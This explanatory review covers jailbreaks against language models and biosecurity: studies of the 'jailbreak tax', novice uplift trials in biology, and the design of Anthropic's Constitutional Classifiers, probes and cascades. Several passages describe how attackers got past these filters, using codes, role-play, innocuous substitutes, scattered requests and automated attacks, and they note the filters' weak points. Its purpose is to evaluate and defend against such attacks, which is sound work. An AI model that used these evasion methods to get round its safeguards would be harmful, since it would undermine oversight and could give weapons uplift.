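A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that agrees to help but then gives nonsense. A confident reply with few details might get 0.25 for specificity and 0.75 for being convincing, for an overall score of 0.5.

Five people rated 1,361 replies by hand. On average, a grader that searched for refusal phrases scored the replies above their median rating by 0.48, nearly half the scale. The StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.01.

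Some of the gap arose because the jailbreaks made the models' answers worse. Souly and colleagues gave disguised requests to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its refusal training. Dolphin answers forbidden questions without a disguise, so any drop in quality had to come from the disguise. They also gave GPT-4o disguised versions of harmless exam questions. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to damage the answers most.

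Most of the 37 jailbreaks scored poorly on average, but an attacker who tried them all and kept the best reply to each question would have scored at least 0.95 on every model tested. The questions were designed so that a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. A high score therefore did not show that the model had supplied rare expertise.

### Measuring the jailbreak tax

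Answers about weapons are hard to grade because graders need expertise and a version of the model without safeguards to compare against. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (*The Jailbreak Tax*, 2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, to refuse biology or mathematics questions, and then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, they reworded arithmetic problems to involve things like bombs, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse.

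They defined the *jailbreak tax* as the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy includes only questions the model answered, so an attack that often fails to get a reply is not mistaken for one that makes the model's answers less accurate.

The eight attacks in the study differed widely in their tax, the share of a model's accuracy lost under the jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. One attack had a tax of 91% on that set, which left the model solving about 8%, and the highest tax overall was 92%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, so the losses came from the attacks and not from the refusal training. Neither an attack's success rate nor the difficulty of the problems predicted the tax. The tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter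 Llama as on the smaller ones. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the worst attack had a tax of 26%.

These results gave developers some hope. If bypassing a model's refusal usually also makes its answer worse, that loss of quality is an extra safeguard that developers didn't have to build. But they can rely on it only if it also occurs in stronger models.

### Stronger models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's own models. The jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, expert red teams and published research. The researchers measured how well the jailbroken models answered five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, which covered graduate-level science, biology knowledge related to biosecurity, practical virology, laboratory protocols and the design of DNA-cloning experiments.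 For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for the wording that worked best. They did the same without a jailbreak.

The table averages their published results over the five tests. The last column is the average of the relative loss on each test.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy under 28 jailbreaks | Share of accuracy lost |
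|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The loss in answer quality from jailbreaking shrinks at every step. Attackers care more about how good the answers are than about how much quality was lost, and the trend in answer quality is steeper. With a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

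Much of the difference arose because most of the jailbreaks disguised the question in some kind of code, which the weaker models often failed to decode. In a sample of transcripts from three models, decoding success correlated strongly with getting the right answer (r = 0.79). As models get better at reading unusual formats, the disguise reduces their accuracy less. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that this skill also made GPT-4 easier to jailbreak than GPT-3.5.

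The jailbreak tax remained on some tests. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on the biosecurity questions, which mostly test recall, and 21.8% on graduate-level science, which needs more reasoning. At maximum reasoning, Opus 4.6's score did not drop on laboratory protocols but fell from 97.0% to 73.2% on cloning design. Zhu and colleagues treat the link between the tax and reasoning as suggestive because it rests on only five tests.

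A small loss of accuracy per answer can also add up. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers in a row, the user cannot spot mistakes, and exam accuracy is a fair guide to each answer. All ten answers would be correct about 17% of the time at 83.6% accuracy, and about 7% of the time at 76.5%. A user who can check answers or ask again would lose much less. In a preliminary test on longer biology tasks, where the model worked as an agent with tools, nine jailbreaks lowered the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. The researchers had adapted these jailbreaks from attacks designed for single questions, so a more careful attacker might lose less.

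Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, and a jailbreak that preserves accuracy is useless if a safeguard blocks it. However, the strongest automated attack in the collection got past those classifiers on most requests and reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary questions very little. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers' arguments that a model is safe should not depend on jailbreaks making its answers less accurate. They studied only Claude models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, but the conclusion still seems right, because a developer who relies on this loss of accuracy needs it to occur with the best attack as well as the average one.

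### Why the 2025 and 2026 results differ

The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The 92% from 2025 is the largest performance loss from any attack, whereas the 7.7% and 33.1% from 2026 are averages over 28 attacks. Both studies found attacks that barely reduced performance. Even in the 2025 study, the worst loss on a Claude model was far smaller than the worst on Llama.

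The remaining difference, that a stronger model helped in 2026 but not in 2025, probably stems from the attacks. Some of the attacks that most degraded answers in 2025 used a second model to rewrite the prompt, which can bury or distort the question. A stronger target model cannot recover information that the rewrite removed. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that kept the question intact but made it harder to read, and a stronger model is better at reading such prompts. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

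The tasks and the effort put into prompting also differed. The largest losses in 2025 were in mathematics, where one wrong step makes the answer wrong, while the 2026 tests were mostly biology. Zhu and colleagues searched for the best of ten ways of asking, which matters more when a prompt is confusing.

### Two studies of novices

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have a model with people who don't as they attempt the same work, because a model's high exam scores do not show that a person can do anything new with it. Two studies from February 2026 made this comparison with novices in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a laboratory trial at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*,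 gave people problems to solve at a computer (*in silico*).

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Main outcome | Completing three laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of problems |
| Result with models | 5.2% | Over 17% |
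| Result without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |

### In the laboratory

The Active Site team recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used a harmless virus to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome required growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

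The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off. Participants therefore did not have to jailbreak the classifiers or accept the worse answers a jailbreak can cause (the "jailbreak tax"), so they should have got at least as much out of these models as an ordinary user with a successful jailbreak.

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks. Success was slightly less common with AI (a ratio of 0.79), but the interval runs from about a quarter as common to 2.6 times as common. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it.

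After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not registered in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right.) The estimated probability that AI helped at least a little was 85.5%. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and those of them who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

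The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models gave no help. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did each task separately rather than as parts of one project, so even the nine who finished did not show that they could make a virus on their own.

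The result surprised people who study this risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 forecasters with strong track records to predict the result. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% success with AI and 12% without. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk.

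*Tacit knowledge*, skills that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words, may be only part of the explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they wanted to watch someone do the work. But growing cells was supposed to be the task that depended most on tacit knowledge, and 55.3% of participants managed it without AI, far more than expected. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it.

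*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined what the models had told participants. It found frequent errors and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same kind of problem, which makes the trial a weaker guide to current models.

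Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

### At a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from access to AI. Ten people without a science background worked through many written problems, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI. People with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers.

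AI improved results on seven of the eight sets of problems. The average score on practical virology was 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On a test about working with human pathogens, the average was 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it.

Zhang and colleagues found an overall odds ratio of 4.16, which they and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, wrongly describe as 4.16 times greater accuracy. An accuracy of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose to roughly three and a half times its original level, which is still a very large effect.

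Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on most of these tests. On several tests the models did better alone than the novices did with them. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone and novices with AI scored 25.3%, so some novices evidently had a better answer available and did not use it.

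The finding about safeguards needs more caution. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite safeguards. That figure is the share in whose written notes a language model found no sign of difficulty. Participants were asked to note where models had been unhelpful or frustrating, but no prompt mentioned safeguards, so anyone who met a refusal and did not write about it was counted as having no difficulty. The same analysis found signs of model refusals in the notes of 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of participants without it. People without AI had no model to refuse them, so the method was probably unreliable.

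Safeguards did sometimes work. When the researchers ran four models alone on a long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. The participants' scores show that the models still gave plenty of help with difficult biology problems despite their safeguards. But those problems came from academic tests, so the study is much weaker evidence of how the models would have treated someone who openly wanted a weapon.

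### Trials with newer models

No laboratory trial of that size with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the smaller studies that preceded Active Site's. In a 2024 exercise, 15 teams planned attacks, some with AI and some without, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly. Two laboratory pilots in 2025 had eight and ten participants, too few for firm conclusions. In a 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores 2.53-fold and the smaller Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold.

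More recent trials have mostly tested planning on paper. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview includes trials in virology and in planning a catastrophic biological scenario. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but none of their plans was fully workable. This suggests AI helps trained people too, at least on paper.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared Reflection's new model, Beam, with the existing Chinese model Kimi K3. It graded the plans on 14 points and involved no laboratory work. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, and says it went no further because the sample was small and one result was extreme. But a small sample makes a real effect harder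 to detect, so it is a poor basis for concluding that there is none. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Is the information already public?

Public information can still be hard to find and use for someone who doesn't know what to look for or which source to trust. Sceptics argue that a jailbreak adds little because the information is already in textbooks and journals, and Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an attacker could have got the same help from a search engine. Both novice studies address this question, because their comparison groups had the internet. On the computer tasks, people with hours to search got only about 5% right.

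One task gives the sceptics some support. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for the long virology problem, and those with AI no longer had an advantage, scoring 53.4% against 58.2% for those without it. Mistakes in the setup make this result less reliable than the others, but it suggests that much of AI's benefit to novices came from help in finding and choosing sources, and that a good source can replace that help.

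Sceptics also argue that knowing a procedure is different from being able to carry it out. The Active Site trial supports this for novices using 2025 models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial's high success rate at growing cells fits their argument, but its low success rate for the whole sequence shows that basic skills are not enough for every route.

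Obtaining materials is a further obstacle that neither study tested. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would have to get equipment and supplies without attracting attention, and companies that sell DNA may screen orders. Better answers from a chatbot do not remove these obstacles, although a model could advise on getting around them.

The main reply to the sceptics is that models can help with troubleshooting. Textbooks usually describe experiments that work, but a novice also needs to know why their own experiment failed. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* concedes that asking a good question already takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials and AI can take a person to the point where they get stuck. SecureBio's virology test covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail at without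 experienced guidance. The models in the Active Site trial often gave bad advice at such points. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores of around 60% on practical virology suggest that current models would give better advice, though only a new trial could show how much better their users would do.

Users may also come to need less manual skill. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the equipment from a request in plain language. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that this lets people order experiments they could not perform themselves. It also notes that experts built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some of its failures, and that its creators did not show that a novice could use it for anything dangerous. OpenAI now has an outside company test how much of a simulated laboratory project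 GPT-6.2 can complete alone (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly says that existing tests may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

Stronger models also offset the jailbreak tax. On cloning design, a task similar to the one most Active Site participants failed, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning averaged 73.2%. Sonnet 4, one of the models those participants used, scored 63.6% without a jailbreak. A user who jailbreaks a 2026 model may therefore get better advice than the trial's participants got from a 2025 model that was not refusing their requests.

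The sceptics have the stronger case for novices using 2025 models. Their case is weaker for 2026 models, and it was never strong for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR stresses that the laboratory trial covered only one kind of attacker, and that trials with experts will be much harder to run. Developers have had to make decisions without expert trials. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could give significant biological uplift, and some real users have sought such help.

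Good evidence also takes a long time to gather. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each model in between. A developer could then tighten a closed model's safeguards if a later trial showed they were too weak. The proposal does not work for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded.

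## Constitutional Classifiers: filters around the model

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can check every message before the model receives it and every reply before the user sees it. Anthropic described its system for this, Constitutional Classifiers, in papers from January 2025 and January 2026. The company turned to filters partly because training the model itself to resist attacks had worked poorly. In its early experiments, a model trained on successful attacks did not reliably resist similar attacks in a new setting, such as computer code instead of ordinary text.

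### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. The published example covers chemical weapons. Its restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and its permitted list includes high-school chemistry, household products and common medicines. The permitted list also includes plainly harmful topics unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons content, and other harms are left to other safeguards.

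Anthropic turns the rules into training examples in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests that fall under each rule.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to them, and another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Models rewrite the examples in many forms, for instance by translating them, paraphrasing them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
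4. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless text from contractors and, for some versions, attacks invented by a model.

Anthropic then trains language models on these examples to act as the classifiers. The rewriting step addresses mismatched generalisation, since a model can easily rewrite the same restricted content in many forms for the classifier to learn from. Classifiers generally became more robust as Anthropic used more kinds of rewriting, more data, or a larger model as the classifier.

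Leaving out the examples generated from the permitted list made the classifiers much worse at catching attacks. Anthropic sets the blocking threshold by limiting how many harmless requests the system may block, then catching as many attacks as it can within that limit. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a very high threshold to stay within the limit, so it misses more attacks.

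Written rules are also easy to change. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Claude Fable 5 and retrained its biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

### Stopping a reply midway

The 2025 system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier blocks restricted requests and attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the output classifier might not be able to read a coded reply.

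The output classifier has to work before the reply is finished, because chatbots show a reply as the model generates it. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the full reply will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates after four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.64, the system stops the reply at the fourth token.

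Each training example has a single label, y, which is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The classifier learns to predict that label from every possible opening of the reply, by minimising

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σ (error in predicting y from the first T′ tokens),

where the sum runs over every length T′ from one token to the full reply. The first term, with a weight of λ, keeps the classifier good at modelling text in general. During training, Anthropic gradually replaces the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, since one high estimate ends the reply and a later low one cannot bring it back. Starting with the highest estimate would make training unstable, because only one token in each reply would then teach the classifier anything.

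A filter like this could still stop a reply too late. To check, Anthropic cut off blocked replies at the point where the output classifier would have stopped them. In about 1.2% of 10,000 attack attempts, the part a user would have seen was already harmful. A software bug caused a similar problem during the bug bounty. The system sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and for a while one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

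### The prototype and its testers

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered CBRN weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and 183 actively took part over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten restricted questions. Anthropic estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Its headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that interval.

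A model graded each answer against a checklist of points that an unguarded model's answers usually contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best report passed on five.

The prototype was far too strict to release. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a system that blocks that much will also block many attacks. On the other hand, the scores probably overstated the testers' successes. The best attacks mostly reworded the questions until they sounded harmless, or drew out answers so long that they matched many checklist points by volume. Anthropic concluded that the testers had mainly exploited the grading.

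The company also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the testers' prompts. With Claude's trained refusals alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the other two layers.

To connect these scores to real harm, Anthropic sketched a project of 50 steps that must all succeed. It assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed advice and 50% of the time with half the detail. The best tester had got full detail on six of the ten questions, so Anthropic assumed full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

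0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the user of an unguarded model succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. With the classifiers, the probability is 0.77⁵⁰, which is about two in a million and roughly 36,000 times lower.

That benefit depends almost entirely on the assumption that the user gets only one try at each step. If the user notices each failure and can attempt every step three times, the chance of success per step rises to 1 − 0.23³, or 98.8%, and the chance of finishing all 50 steps is about 54%. Without the classifiers, the user would finish 99% of the time, so the classifiers would cut the risk by less than half. Anthropic calls the model illustrative and acknowledges that real users could recover from some errors, but the calculation still shows how much of the protection comes from making retries slow, expensive or likely to attract attention.

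### A version people could use

The improved version used smaller classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts to test it. The prompts worked 86% of the time on Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. This was a static test, so attackers could not adapt their prompts.

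The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals, too few for Anthropic to distinguish from chance. The effect was larger for chemistry. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry conversations, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself, and 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to tell advanced work from weapons work.

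For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, in more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got past all eight questions, all in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, because it required supplying parts of one answer and changing the approach for some of the other questions. The successful participants hid what they were asking for with codes, role-play and harmless-sounding substitutes for technical terms. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

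The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as people found them. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week.

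### Checking the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. Some attacks scattered a request through harmless-looking material. Others had the model phrase its reply so that it seemed innocent without the request, which the output classifier could not see.

The 2026 system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses an *exchange classifier*, which checks the reply together with the conversation that led to it. A reply that swaps chemical names for odd substitutes may look like a recipe when read alone, but its meaning is much clearer next to the message that set up the substitution.

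Anthropic compared four designs by paying people to attack them. It recorded a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single attack got passing answers to at least six of eight CBRN questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
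| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older design. Four of the 13 attacks on the older design got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and testers took 100 hours to find it.

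These counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and the final system had one. If the new system were no better, a result that low would occur about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The improvement is plausible, since each change addressed a known weakness, but the table is weak evidence of how large it is.

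### The cost of a cascade

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older design, because a larger model now had to check every reply. Anthropic reduced the cost with a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The expected cost of checking an exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates.

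In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the cost is

0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433,

which is 57% less than running the expensive classifier on everything. The complete system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, partly because Anthropic had also switched to newer models and made its software more efficient.

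A cascade saves money, but it protects less well than two classifiers that can each block a reply. The second stage only checks replies that the first stage flags, so an attacker only has to fool the cheaper first classifier. Anthropic therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data. This causes false alarms, but the second stage can clear them before the user notices anything.

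The first stage used about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to run on all traffic. To reduce the total much further, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

### Probes as the first stage

An activation probe turns the model's internal numbers at each token into an estimate of harm:

p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of internal numbers, W is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the image classifier with a thousand inputs. The model has already computed ψ, so the probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model that Anthropic uses as an example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

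Training the probe is harder than running it. Two conversations can start with the same harmless paragraph, after which one asks for help with a weapon and the other does not. The label covers the whole conversation, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph. Anthropic instead weights each token by how harmful the probe already thinks it is:

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

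In this formula, zₜ is the probe's score at token t, the sum runs over every token s in the conversation, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −3 and +2, the third token gets almost 99% of the weight. Training therefore doesn't penalize the probe for treating the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but it heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless one. Anthropic also averages the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one strange word does not get a whole reply flagged.

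On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports the idea that different kinds of safeguards make more independent mistakes, although the test replayed old attacks that nobody had designed to fool a probe.

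The final system uses the probe as its first stage. If the probe escalates an exchange, a Haiku 4.5 classifier scores it as well, and the decision rests on a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic. With c₁ close to zero, the cost is

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055,

about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. This matches the saving that Anthropic reports.

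The paper's headline 40-fold cost reduction compares the final system with the exchange classifier, the most expensive design in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the older pair of classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### The refusal rate and the missing universal jailbreak

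Anthropic ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 and found that it would refuse 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for an older design in 2025, but that figure came from about 19 conversations and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its newer measurement of the older design is 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs immediately before it, so its main advantage over them is lower cost.

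Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and Anthropic says none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that got passing answers to all eight questions. An answer passed if it matched at least half as many checklist points as one from a model without safeguards. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, must have gotten passing answers to six or seven of the questions, so a user with that attack would have had most of the information the test was meant to protect.

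The result also covers only the people in the bounty programme. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Later attackers may also find one for the final system, as they have for every earlier system.

### Most blocks are mistakes

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds almost perfect, but most of the people it affects have done nothing wrong. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations and blocks 0.05% of them:

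10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 blocks.

Suppose also that ten of the users want help with a weapon, and that each has one conversation. Even if the classifiers catch all ten, the share of blocks that are correct is at most

10 / 5,000 = 0.2%.

The other 4,990 blocks stop harmless conversations, which is 499 mistakes for every correct block. If the system wrongly blocked a tenth as many harmless conversations, 98% of its blocks would still be mistakes. Malicious users are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

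The classifiers are still useful. For most people a mistaken block is a nuisance, and a developer may reasonably accept thousands of them to stop ten people from getting help with a weapon. But the mistakes limit what the developer can do after a block, because banning or reporting everyone whose conversation triggered a classifier would punish hundreds of innocent users for each guilty one.

Repeated blocks are much better evidence of malicious use than a single block. Suppose the same 10 million conversations come from 100,000 people who have 100 each, and that false positives occur at random. The chance that a harmless user gets three or more blocks is about 0.002%, so about two people would. If the ten malicious users keep trying and also reach three blocks each, they make up ten of the roughly twelve accounts with at least three blocks.

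In practice, however, false positives are concentrated among certain users. A virologist or a chemistry student may set off the classifiers every day, so a list of frequently blocked accounts would contain many such people. A reviewer would need to look at what each user was asking for and whether they were disguising it. Reviewing this list is still far more practical than investigating 5,000 separate blocks.

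### Watching for many flagged attempts

Repeated blocks became more important as evidence when automated attacks improved. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's researchers defeated Anthropic's deployed classifiers with a fully automated attack.

The institute doubts that better classifiers alone will solve the problem. It recommends monitoring across many interactions, so that a developer can notice a long series of similar flagged attempts even if no single message reveals much. Its researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and they expect that an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. After its 2025 demonstration, Anthropic similarly proposed investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updating the classifiers if those users had found a weakness. Since the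 institute shared its results, Anthropic and OpenAI have added specific countermeasures.

Monitoring has limits too. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested monitors they had built themselves. Judging similar queries as a group stopped existing automated attacks but not adapted ones, and it raised the share of harmless queries blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. That increase would be hard to justify on general traffic. A developer could instead use the groups only to choose which accounts to investigate, which would avoid the extra blocks.

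### Whether a weaker filter can catch everything

Anthropic's later classifiers use much less compute than the models they guard, and in theory this gap limits what they can catch. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some models no efficient filter on the input can catch every harmful prompt.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. In a toy example with n = 33 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16.

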